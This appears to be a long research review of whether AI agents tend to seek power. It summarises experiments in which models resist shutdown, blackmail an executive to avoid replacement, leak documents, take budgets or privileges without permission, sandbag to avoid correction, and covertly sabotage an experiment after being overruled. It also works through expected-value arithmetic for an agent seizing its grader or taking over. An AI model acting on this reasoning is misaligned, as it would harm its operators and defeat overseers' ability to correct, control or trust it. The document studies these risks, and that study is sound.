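Snapshots show that a trait has become more common, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits of a model more common. It is meant to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with quantities that researchers can compare and test. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework in different reinforcement-learning set-ups.

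*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A made-up example shows why variety could matter. Suppose a robot can do each training task either by a habit that works only for that task or by working out what its grader wants, and each habit starts out 1,000 times as likely as the grader method. Both methods earn full marks, and each training session doubles the weight of both. If all 20 sessions use the same task, the habit remains 1,000 times as likely. If they use 20 different tasks, each habit doubles only once, but the grader method doubles 20 times because it works on every task, so it ends up about 500 times as likely as any one habit.

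If the habit instead starts out a million times as likely, the grader method needs only one more task to come out ahead. In the essay's own model, enough variety can also make up for a low starting probability, but the variety required grows faster as that probability falls.

A variety of tasks should help any method that carries over between them, though. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Doing what users ask also works on nearly every task, so variety alone gives no reason to expect reward-seeking to beat it. Reward-seeking has an advantage only on tasks where the grader rewards something other than what users want. Developers can make such tasks rarer by writing better graders.

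*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to use a model's state before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate examples, to predict how its behaviour would change during that training. The initial frequency of a behaviour had some predictive value, but the frequency could change dramatically later. Predictions improved when the developers combined it with the behaviour's selective advantage, meaning how much more reward the behaviour earned than the alternatives. The developers also predicted how far changes to the reward function would suppress misbehaviour.

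A count of goals leaves out the initial frequency and the selective advantage, which together would determine w in the shutdown example. But van der Weij and colleagues' framework, like the method in the Beam report, deals with traits that researchers have already decided to measure. To predict power-seeking this way, researchers would have to define it as a trait, find out how often a model shows it before reinforcement learning, and measure whether it earns extra reward. If no training task rewards an agent for gaining more access than it needs, selection gives that behaviour no direct advantage. The behaviour could still appear later as a means to a goal that training selected for other reasons.

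### From reward-seeking to power-seeking

An agent can seek reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by scoring well so that its developers don't modify it. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish these two kinds of agent, because both change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader change. The difference matters for forecasting power-seeking, since the second kind has no reason to please its graders once they can no longer affect it.

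Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect agents that simply seek reward. An agent with a hidden long-term goal needs extra reasoning to seek reward only while that serves the goal. If the agent never uses this reasoning during training, the reasoning might disappear and leave an agent that simply seeks reward. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a speculative essay, argues that agents trained across many environments will still face strong pressure to preserve themselves and accumulate resources. The two arguments are compatible if resources help an agent score well in most environments. Neither work measures how often training produces each kind of agent.

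An agent that values only reward might still seek power, because controlling the grader would secure the reward. Whether it would try depends on how much reward it expects otherwise. Suppose an agent earns 95 per cent of the maximum reward by doing its tasks, and would get the maximum if it seized control of the grader but nothing if it tried and failed. If the rewards would last equally long either way, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 95 per cent. But if the agent expects its developers to replace it after 10 more tasks, and control would secure the maximum reward for the equivalent of 1,000 tasks, a chance of just under 1 per cent is enough.

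The two agents in this example have the same final goal and the same score in training. To tell them apart, a forecaster would need to know how far into the future each agent values reward and how long it expects to keep receiving it. The tests on o3 did not measure either of these.

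## What have experiments with language-model agents found?

The theorems describe agents whose goals nobody can observe. With language models, researchers can assign a goal, replace it with its opposite, reword the instructions and count the model's actions over hundreds of runs.

When a model avoids shutdown or takes resources without permission, there are at least four possible explanations. Each suggests a different way to stop the behaviour.

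| Explanation | What should stop the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Power is a means to the goal someone assigned | Removing the goal, or making the power useless for it |
| The model misreads its instructions | Saying clearly which instruction takes priority |
| The model imitates AI characters in the text it learned from | Changing that text, or the character the model plays |
| Training gave the model a tendency to keep or gain power | Changing the training (rewording the task should do little) |

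More than one of these explanations can be true. The assigned-goal explanation is closest to instrumental convergence, because power is only a means to that goal. A trained tendency could also result from convergence, if keeping power helped on many training tasks.

The best evidence for convergence would be that models with many unrelated goals usually choose whichever of two options gives them more power, without anyone asking them to value power. If models turned down power whenever their goal didn't require it, power might still be useful for most goals, but a forecaster would need to know a model's goal to predict much about its choices.

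### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In the best-known shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the experiment the most comprehensive assessment so far.

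Those models had a task to finish and had not been told to allow the shutdown. When the user's prompt told them to allow it, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses a stricter measure that counts anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Each version had 1,000 runs.

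| Version | Runs without immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 93% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 16% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority | 0% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 0% |
| Shutdown only after the maths is finished | 0% |

The clarified prompts also explained how to comply, because Gemini sometimes inferred that it should do nothing. With the same prompts, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs each. BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, published a small replication on its blog. It found that o4-mini resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs with one of Palisade's original prompts, but never with DeepMind's wording.

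Shutdown removes the model's remaining options in every version, so a forecast based only on power would be much the same in each row of the table. But the observed rate ranges from 93 per cent to zero. The model's instructions about priorities predict its behaviour far better.

The last row also counts against a strong wish to survive for its own sake, since a model with such a wish would still have a reason to resist shutdown after the maths was done. But the test is weak, because switching off one machine doesn't destroy a model that runs on many others. Gemini also often treated the shutdown notice as a possible trick. Among the runs where it failed to comply, its output raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge in a third of those without an advance instruction to allow shutdown, and in 89 per cent of those with one.

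Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's results that dangerous agents would resist shutdown: nothing harmful was at stake, it was one study of one task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions eliminated it. The first and last reasons seem strong, but the point about Grok 4 seems weaker because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs until they were told not to. In Palisade's tests, o4-mini resisted in 23.4 per cent of runs even though its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, told it to allow shutdown.

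A reader of the DeepMind post objected that the clearer prompts don't remove the convergent reasoning, because the models still reason that staying on would help them but give more weight to explicit instructions. In reply, one of the researchers distinguished narrow convergence, where a model avoids shutdown because it would stop the current task, from general convergence, where training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought that narrow convergence and instruction-following explained all the results. The reader answered that narrow convergence was the whole worry, because a more capable model could apply the same reasoning to many more tasks.

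They agree on most of the facts. Narrow convergence lets a forecaster make some predictions without knowing the agent's task, as long as the agent has one and shutdown would interrupt it. But the results of these experiments depended on how much weight the models gave to the task and to the instruction, and a definition of power doesn't include those weights.

### Does it matter which goal the model has?

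Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) varied the threat to the model and the model's goal separately. Sixteen models played an agent that read a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that day, and it could try to stop this by blackmailing him. In another, it could leak confidential documents to a rival firm that shared its goal. The researchers usually created a goal conflict by telling the model to serve American interests while the company moved in a more global direction. Each reported rate comes from 100 runs.

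| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Average of all 16 models | 62% | 33% | 60% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none of them blackmailed anyone, and there was only one leak. So the models weren't simply prone to misuse whatever they found in the inbox.

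The assigned-goal explanation fits GPT-4.1's behavior well. GPT-4.1 faced replacement in both versions of the blackmail experiment, but blackmailed only when it also had a goal that its replacement would abandon. The explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 4, which usually blackmailed even when it had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. In that version, some models wrote that losing them would hurt the company, some distrusted the description of the new model, and some just asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic's researchers suspect a combination of causes.

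The leaks are a problem for predicting harm from power alone. The prompt guaranteed that the model would not be shut down or restricted, and that leaking would not increase its influence in the company. The models still leaked 60 per cent of the time on average, because leaking served the goal.

To test whether the particular goal mattered, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four opposing pairs. Every goal produced some leaks, which is roughly what someone who believes in convergence would expect of a useful means. But the rates varied widely: 84 per cent for promoting individual autonomy, 57 per cent for American interests, 18 per cent for collective welfare and 2 per cent for putting ethical principles first. If the eight goals are equally common, a forecaster who doesn't know the goal does best by always guessing that a run won't end in a leak, which is right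 about 66 per cent of the time. Knowing the goal raises this to 78 per cent.

Misunderstood instructions can't explain all of this behaviour. When Claude Opus 4 faced both a threat and a conflict, direct orders not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent and its leak rate from 96 to 75 per cent. Models often wrote that an action was unethical and then took it.

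The scenarios were far from typical, though. The researchers blocked the harmless ways out and kept adjusting the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, reports an informal test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line of the system prompt, along with the reply that real prompts are often badly written too. It is also unclear whether the models believed the scenarios were real. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test.

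In other evaluations, goal instructions also strongly affected how models behaved. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that goals in the system prompt significantly influenced how often GPT-5 deceived people. This deception sometimes included underperforming on purpose so that nobody would remove a capability GPT-5 needed for a long-term goal. Fortune (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which scheming or sabotage for self-preservation nearly disappeared when the prompts no longer stressed the goal. The researchers noted that businesses almost never use such emphasis in their prompts.

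### Offering power that the task doesn't need

A better test of convergence would keep the available power roughly the same and vary whether it helps the agent reach its goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes close to this. It uses seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included spending another team's budget, using an account with higher privileges, and interfering with controls that would shut a machine down. Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

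The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the version:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Same, but with vague rules about the shortcut | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

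When the shortcut was permitted, models used it in 17 of 210 runs where it helped with the task and in 1 of 210 where it didn't. Permission was the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that usefulness affects whether models take the shortcut. It is also evidence against forecasts that ignore goals, because extra budget or access gives an agent more options whether or not the current task needs them, yet the models almost never took it when it had no use.

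The result also bears on the assumption that indifferent agents choose at random. In the repaired-kitchen example, a quarter of all possible robots go to the kitchen only because of that assumption. If they went to the pantry by default, the kitchen's share would fall from three-quarters to a half. A model that cares only about its task has no reason to take or refuse a useless permission, and on these figures it follows the official procedure. Predictions that assume indifferent agents split evenly will therefore tend to overstate how often such models gain power.

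Models took the most shortcuts when the official route was blocked, and their behaviour suggests that they were trying to finish the job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed that 83 were shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official route first. When its budget fell short, for example, GLM-5.1 took credits from another team and described this as protecting the service. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

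Saying that success was critical made no difference. The official route was still open in that version, so a model could put more weight on success and still not need the shortcut. Anthropic's scenarios had closed the alternatives, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the evidence that strongly worded goals increase misbehaviour.

How often agents took the shortcut depended more on the model than on most of the conditions. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in 17 per cent of their runs, compared with 2.2 per cent for the other eight models combined. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. All ten models had the same options, so a measure of power based only on options can't explain the difference. In a small follow-up with the blocked route, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so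 did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 transcripts in which a model clearly wrote that it might be in a test, although a model can suspect this without writing it. The tasks were short and had no real users, so the 5.1 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often deployed models do such things.

### Playing a part

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text before it is trained to be an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that this text includes much discussion of how AI systems behave, and that later training may not fully overwrite what a model learns from it. A model in a story-like scenario about its own replacement might therefore act as an AI in such a story would.

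The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's later investigation of why its Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether behavioural training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, whether the conduct had spread from other parts of training, or whether safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap is largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations, so it didn't teach the models how to behave as agents with tools, and they fell back on expectations from the text they had been trained on earlier.

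One test varied only the name of the AI in a fictional scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI had a name other than Claude. The name does not affect which options the AI has or which of them would serve its assigned goal.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model, which had not yet learned to be an assistant, on invented stories about AI systems that behave well. Misbehaviour fell even though the stories were not about blackmail or anything else in the tests. A larger set of stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. This is strong evidence that text can shift the behaviour, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the misbehaviour, because good examples might also suppress a tendency that came from somewhere else.

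Training the models on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma, worked just as well.

A low score on an old test can mislead a forecaster. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on dilemmas like those in the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

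A model that imitates characters may also be reasoning instrumentally. Characters in stories usually protect themselves in order to achieve something, and a model that imitates one may also imitate the character's planning. That would explain why Anthropic's models misbehaved only when they faced a threat or a conflict. In that case, the relevant goals are the ones the training text tends to give such characters, and there is no reason to expect those goals to be spread evenly over all possible outcomes.

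In 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models would also act to prevent another model from being shut down. According to Fortune, their prompts didn't stress the importance of finishing a task. Keeping another model running does little for most assigned goals, so those goals explain this behavior poorly. A second Fortune (2026) article says the researchers' possible explanations include human patterns of protecting others and a general reluctance to harm other agents. One could test between these explanations by replacing the other model with an ordinary program that does the same work and checking whether the models still protect it.

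*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models in a fictional AI laboratory. Each model's job was to run an experiment that would remove some of an AI system's ability to report on itself. According to the project's records, the model had already objected out of concern for the system's welfare, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 7, Claude Opus 4.8 in 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2.

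Interfering prevented the models from completing their assigned task, so the task gave them no reason to interfere. But the records had in effect given each model an opinion and a grievance, so the result doesn't show that the models would have objected on their own. Testing a version without the recorded objection would help show whether they acted from a trained concern for AI welfare or were staying in character. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they deliberately looked for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few of the models, so the rates don't rank the models reliably.

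### What reinforcement learning does to the rate

If training teaches models to seek power, the tendency should grow as training goes on. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues created the benchmark InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 tasks on subjects such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception, and a second model judges each answer. But comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, data and much else.

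Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided this problem in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by running the test on 16 successive snapshots of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems.

| Stage of training | Answers judged to show instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
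| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on people's preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first and last of these stages, the model stopped showing the behaviour on 13 tasks and started showing it on 3. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell overall, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code give a model little direct reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone.

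These results count against the simple claim that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking, but they are harder to interpret than they look. A second judging model agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at step 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final model, so the size of the peak is uncertain. The researchers also capped the length of every response. If later snapshots reason for longer before answering, some may have reached the cap before writing anything the judge would count.

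InstrumentalEval also can't distinguish a trained tendency from the other explanations. One task tells the model to maximise productivity and warns that the boss may replace it if the project seems to be failing. A model that writes a misleading report could be pursuing the assigned goal, trying to avoid replacement or continuing the story as expected. The test scores written responses rather than actions taken with real tools.

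Researchers could isolate a trained tendency by training a goal into a model instead of writing it in the prompt, and then offering the model power in a setting that looks nothing like the training. If models with many different trained goals all took the power with no goal in the prompt, this would be better evidence of general convergence than any of the shutdown tests. The study of reward-seeking in o3 changed models' beliefs in a similar way, but it measured whom they tried to please, not whether they sought power.

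### Do models' preferences look symmetric?

Most of the theorems treat an agent's goals as drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the stated preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model to choose between two outcomes, swapping the order to cancel out any bias towards the first option, and used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome.

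Larger models came closer to the agents in the theorems. They made fewer circular choices, and the largest models made them in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled groups of three outcomes. The utility that larger models gave to a lottery was also closer to its expected utility. When answering open questions, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is fairly consistent, but a forecaster who assumed that they always maximise utility would still often be wrong.

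The models' preferences don't look like independent draws from a symmetric distribution. Such draws would be unrelated on average, but the models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable. Their views on 150 US policy proposals also clustered together. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models learned from much of the same text.

Anyone who has seen these results and wants to predict another model trained on similar text should expect similar preferences, and so should not use a symmetric distribution. A defender of symmetry could reply that the 23 models amount to a single draw, because they share training text. It seems right that, before the measurement, someone who knew nothing about that text might have had no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another.

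Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and separated coercive from non-coercive power. Models tended to give higher ratings to outcomes that brought non-coercive power, and this tendency did not change with model size. Larger models mostly gave low ratings to outcomes that brought coercive power, although a few highly capable ones still rated them highly.

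Symmetric final goals could explain the liking for non-coercive power, but they don't easily explain why most of the larger models rated coercive power badly. Agents with random final goals might value an outcome such as owning property because it helps them pursue other things. By the same reasoning, they would also value coercive power, unless they expected people to resist or punish it. More likely, text or training taught the models to object to coercion itself, in which case their final goals are not symmetric.

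Larger models were also less willing to accept a future in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles goal preservation, one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. But it is a stated preference about a described future, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values. The power results have the same limitation, because a model that says it dislikes coercion may still use it when it has no other way to complete a task, as the blackmail experiments suggest.

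The same method could help predict whether a model would choose the remove or the boost vending machine, which symmetry does not determine. Mazeika and colleagues already ask models to compare guaranteed outcomes with lotteries. Similar questions could show whether a model is easy or hard to please. If the model acts on the preferences it states, this would predict which machine it chooses.

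## Can the results be used to forecast AI taking power from people?

The experiments offered language models small amounts of power, such as another team's budget or a few more minutes of running time, but forecasts of catastrophe concern agents that could take control from people altogether. No predictive ranking covers every choice, though Tarsney argues that these gaps matter less when an agent has a good chance of gaining power over nearly everything.

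### When almost everything is within reach

An agent with absolute power could reach every point in the triangle of lotteries, so no expected utility maximiser could do better anywhere else. Tarsney thinks real agents are very unlikely to achieve absolute power, so his argument relies on near-absolute power instead.

Suppose a robot that controlled the whole office could give any outcome it picked a probability of 99 per cent, leaving half a per cent for each of the other two. The boost machine never pushes an outcome's probability below 20 per cent, so its region lies well inside the region for control of the office. By interiority, every robot that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would rather control the office. Interiority doesn't rank control of the office against the remove machine, because the remove machine can rule an outcome out entirely and control of the office can't. But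 if a robot's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, it prefers the remove machine only if its second choice is worth more than about 0.99. Few robots would therefore prefer the remove machine, unless nearly all of them value their second choice almost as much as their first.

Tarsney correctly argues that a small cut in what an agent can do makes only a small difference to its expected utility. He says the same about the share of agents that choose a position, but a small cut can change that share a lot by breaking a tie. Suppose robots choose between absolute power and guaranteed tea. The third that like tea best are indifferent, and half of them choose power, so five-sixths of all robots do. If power means only 99 per cent control, all of that third choose tea. With independent uniform utilities, the share of all robots choosing power drops to about two-thirds.

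So an agent that can already get what it wants has little to gain from even near-absolute power. Tarsney expects most expected utility maximisers to be tempted by such power unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides. In a world like the present one, by contrast, he notes that even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and that pursuing power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. If AI agents live in a world like that, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

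### What an attempt could cost

Tarsney doesn't calculate how good an agent's best peaceful alternative must be to outweigh the temptation to seize power, but we can. Suppose a failed attempt is worth 0 to the agent, near-absolute power is worth 1, and the best peaceful alternative is worth v. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is then worth p, so the agent tries only if p is greater than v. A chance just above 10 per cent is enough if v is 0.1, but the chance must be above 95 per cent if v is 0.95, as it was for the agent that could seize control of its grader.

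The value of v depends on the agent's situation as well as its goals. Suppose a robot can try to seize control of the office, getting its favourite outcome if it succeeds and its least favourite if it fails. The table gives the share of robots that would try, for four peaceful alternatives and two chances of success, assuming utilities are independent and uniformly distributed.

| Alternative to seizing control | Robots that try at 50% | Robots that try at 90% |
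|---|---|---|
| Faulty machine (each outcome equally likely) | 50% | 100% |
| Boost machine | 0% | 100% |
| Remove machine | 0% | 80% |
| Kitchen with a working door | 17% | 30% |

Some of these figures don't depend on the uniform distribution. With the faulty machine, v is never above two-thirds, so we can forecast without knowing a robot's goals that it will try when its chance of success is 90 per cent, provided it has any preference at all. With a working kitchen, two-thirds of robots already have their favourite drink, so at most a third will ever try, whichever symmetric distribution we use. The figure of 80 per cent for the remove machine could be almost anything under a different distribution, because it depends on how many robots are easy to please.

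As the number of possible outcomes grows, the range of chances of success in which a forecaster can ignore the robots' goals shrinks. If the faulty machine had ten equally likely outcomes, v would be 0.1 for a robot that wanted only one of them and 0.9 for a robot that wanted to avoid only one. If the chance of success is between 0.1 and 0.9, a forecaster who doesn't know what the robots want can't say whether they will try.

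v also depends on how bad failure would be, because the scale starts at failure. Suppose an agent's present life is 95 per cent as good as the best possible outcome, and a failed attempt would leave it at 90 per cent. The agent would gain as much from success as it would lose from failure, so any chance of success above one half is enough. A contented agent is therefore safe only if it would lose a lot from failure compared with what it could gain from success.

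### What else has to be in place

In the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sets out what has to be true for an AI system to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. He complains that people often appeal to instrumental convergence without looking at an agent's options and motives as a whole, and in a footnote he calls his own 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of this.

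Carlsmith's first conditions, on agency, are that the system makes plans, acts on them, and sticks to them long enough to carry them out. It must also consider seizing power as an option. A language model that can write a good business plan doesn't meet these conditions if it didn't choose its output by comparing where different outputs would lead. The conditions on motivation are that the system cares about results in the world over a long enough period to get power and use it. An agent that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be. Carlsmith thinks companies are heading towards systems that meet most of these conditions, because a good artificial employee would meet them. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many valuable tasks are short.

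He is least sure about incentives, where he compares the agent's best way of seizing power with its best alternative. In one of his examples, an employee could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her current life, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught.

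The condition that p must exceed v leaves out the employee's dislike of lying and stealing. If the act itself makes an agent worse off by c, whether or not it succeeds, p must exceed v + c. Suppose getting caught is worth 0 to the employee and life on the run with the money is worth 1. If stealing itself makes her worse off by 0.2, a 50% chance of success will tempt her only if her present life is worth less than 0.3. If v + c is 1 or more, an agent won't try even when success is certain.

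Tarsney's reason for not expecting such an aversion was that the forecaster knows nothing about the agent's preferences. We usually know something about the preferences of systems that people train. Carlsmith expected, in a 2021 report, that training would select strongly against any power-seeking that developers can see. If so, a forecaster has reason to expect an aversion, but still has to find out how strong it is and whether it holds in situations unlike those in training.

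All this is simpler if an agent can take over the world very easily and in many different ways, and Carlsmith thinks many of the classic writers had such an agent in mind. It is almost certain to succeed, so it needn't worry about failure, and if it objects to some methods, it can look for others. It then needs only to prefer having taken over to its best alternative, so weak forms of instrumental convergence would be enough to predict an attempt.

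The argument about methods depends on what the agent objects to. Suppose each possible method has a 90 per cent chance of involving something the agent won't do. If those chances are independent, there is a 35 per cent chance that the agent will reject all of ten methods, and almost no chance that it will reject all of a hundred. But an agent that objects to ruling people at all will reject every method for the same reason, however many there are. Carlsmith also allows that if developers had good control over what an agent won't do, the supply of alternative methods might not be such a problem in practice.

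He finds it "disturbingly plausible", though not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent could take over alone if AI capabilities rise very fast. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new one. He considers it harder to avoid a situation in which several systems could take over together, since the systems doing the monitoring might take part. Forecasting such a takeover needs extra premises, including how strongly the systems' behaviour is correlated. If a takeover requires three systems and each has a 20 per cent chance of taking part, the chance that all three do is 0.8 per cent when they are independent. It is 20 per cent when they share the same flaw, and copies of one model are close to this case.

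### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Beyond showing that agents will pursue what would help them, the argument for existential risk needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He observes that nearly everyone pursues money to some degree, far fewer people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Most people would fail if they tried, but he thinks most also find the prospect unappealing. In terms of the cost condition, they don't value world domination much more than the life they have.

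Thorstad then accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting". Their theorems are about agents avoiding shutdown, which he says belongs to a later stage of the argument for existential risk. At that stage, it answers people who think we could simply switch off a system that was trying to disempower us. It doesn't show that a system would try to disempower us in the first place. For the theorems to show that, an agent would have to regard disempowering humanity as necessary for staying on.

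The charge is fair as a description of what Turner and colleagues proved, and they offered the rest as a conjecture. Thorstad perhaps draws the line between the stages too sharply, because an agent that stops its operators from switching it off has already taken some control from them. But it may have no reason to take the rest of their control, since having some power can make an agent less willing to risk it for more. Suppose an agent's only goal is to stay on, and hiding a few copies of itself would give it a 95 per cent chance of doing so. If a failed takeover would mean losing the copies as well, it should attempt one only if the chance of success is above 95 per cent.

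That reasoning fails for an agent that always wants much more, such as one that values every additional paperclip equally. Thorstad describes two kinds of badly misaligned agent that would fit a forecast of catastrophe: one that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, and one that values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. He says nobody has given a good argument that training will produce such agents. In the cost condition, they have a small c or a small v, and the theorems give no estimate of either.

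### Does one agent's gain mean another's loss?

A forecast that AI agents will gain power doesn't imply that people will lose it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would go along with anything else one of them suggested. By his definition, each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and one more person could be given that power without reducing anyone else's.

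Each friend's power depends on how the others behave. If one starts insisting on anchovies, the others can no longer get whatever they ask for, even though they have as much money as before and can still speak. Tarsney suggests that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because an agent can then be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that seeks power under those conditions will also seek, to some extent, to disempower others. He leaves it to future work to determine exactly when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal.

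An AI agent that always deferred to people could be extremely capable and still leave them with as much power as before, or more. But they would have that power only as long as the agent kept deferring. Conflict also requires the agents to care about the same thing. A robot that wants tea and a person who wants the lights off can both get their way, unless they need the same electricity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model covers this kind of conflict, in which an agent has a use for resources in a region that matters to someone else.

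People can also lose power without anyone gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI could cause humanity to lose control even if no AI system took control. For example, if faulty software brought down a country's electricity and payments for months, its government could do far less, but the software would have gained no power. Instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect such a failure, so a forecast based only on power-seeking will miss it.

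### What carries Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's 2021 report is the best-known attempt to quantify the whole argument. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

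| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable systems that plan and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
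| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He warns against taking the numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

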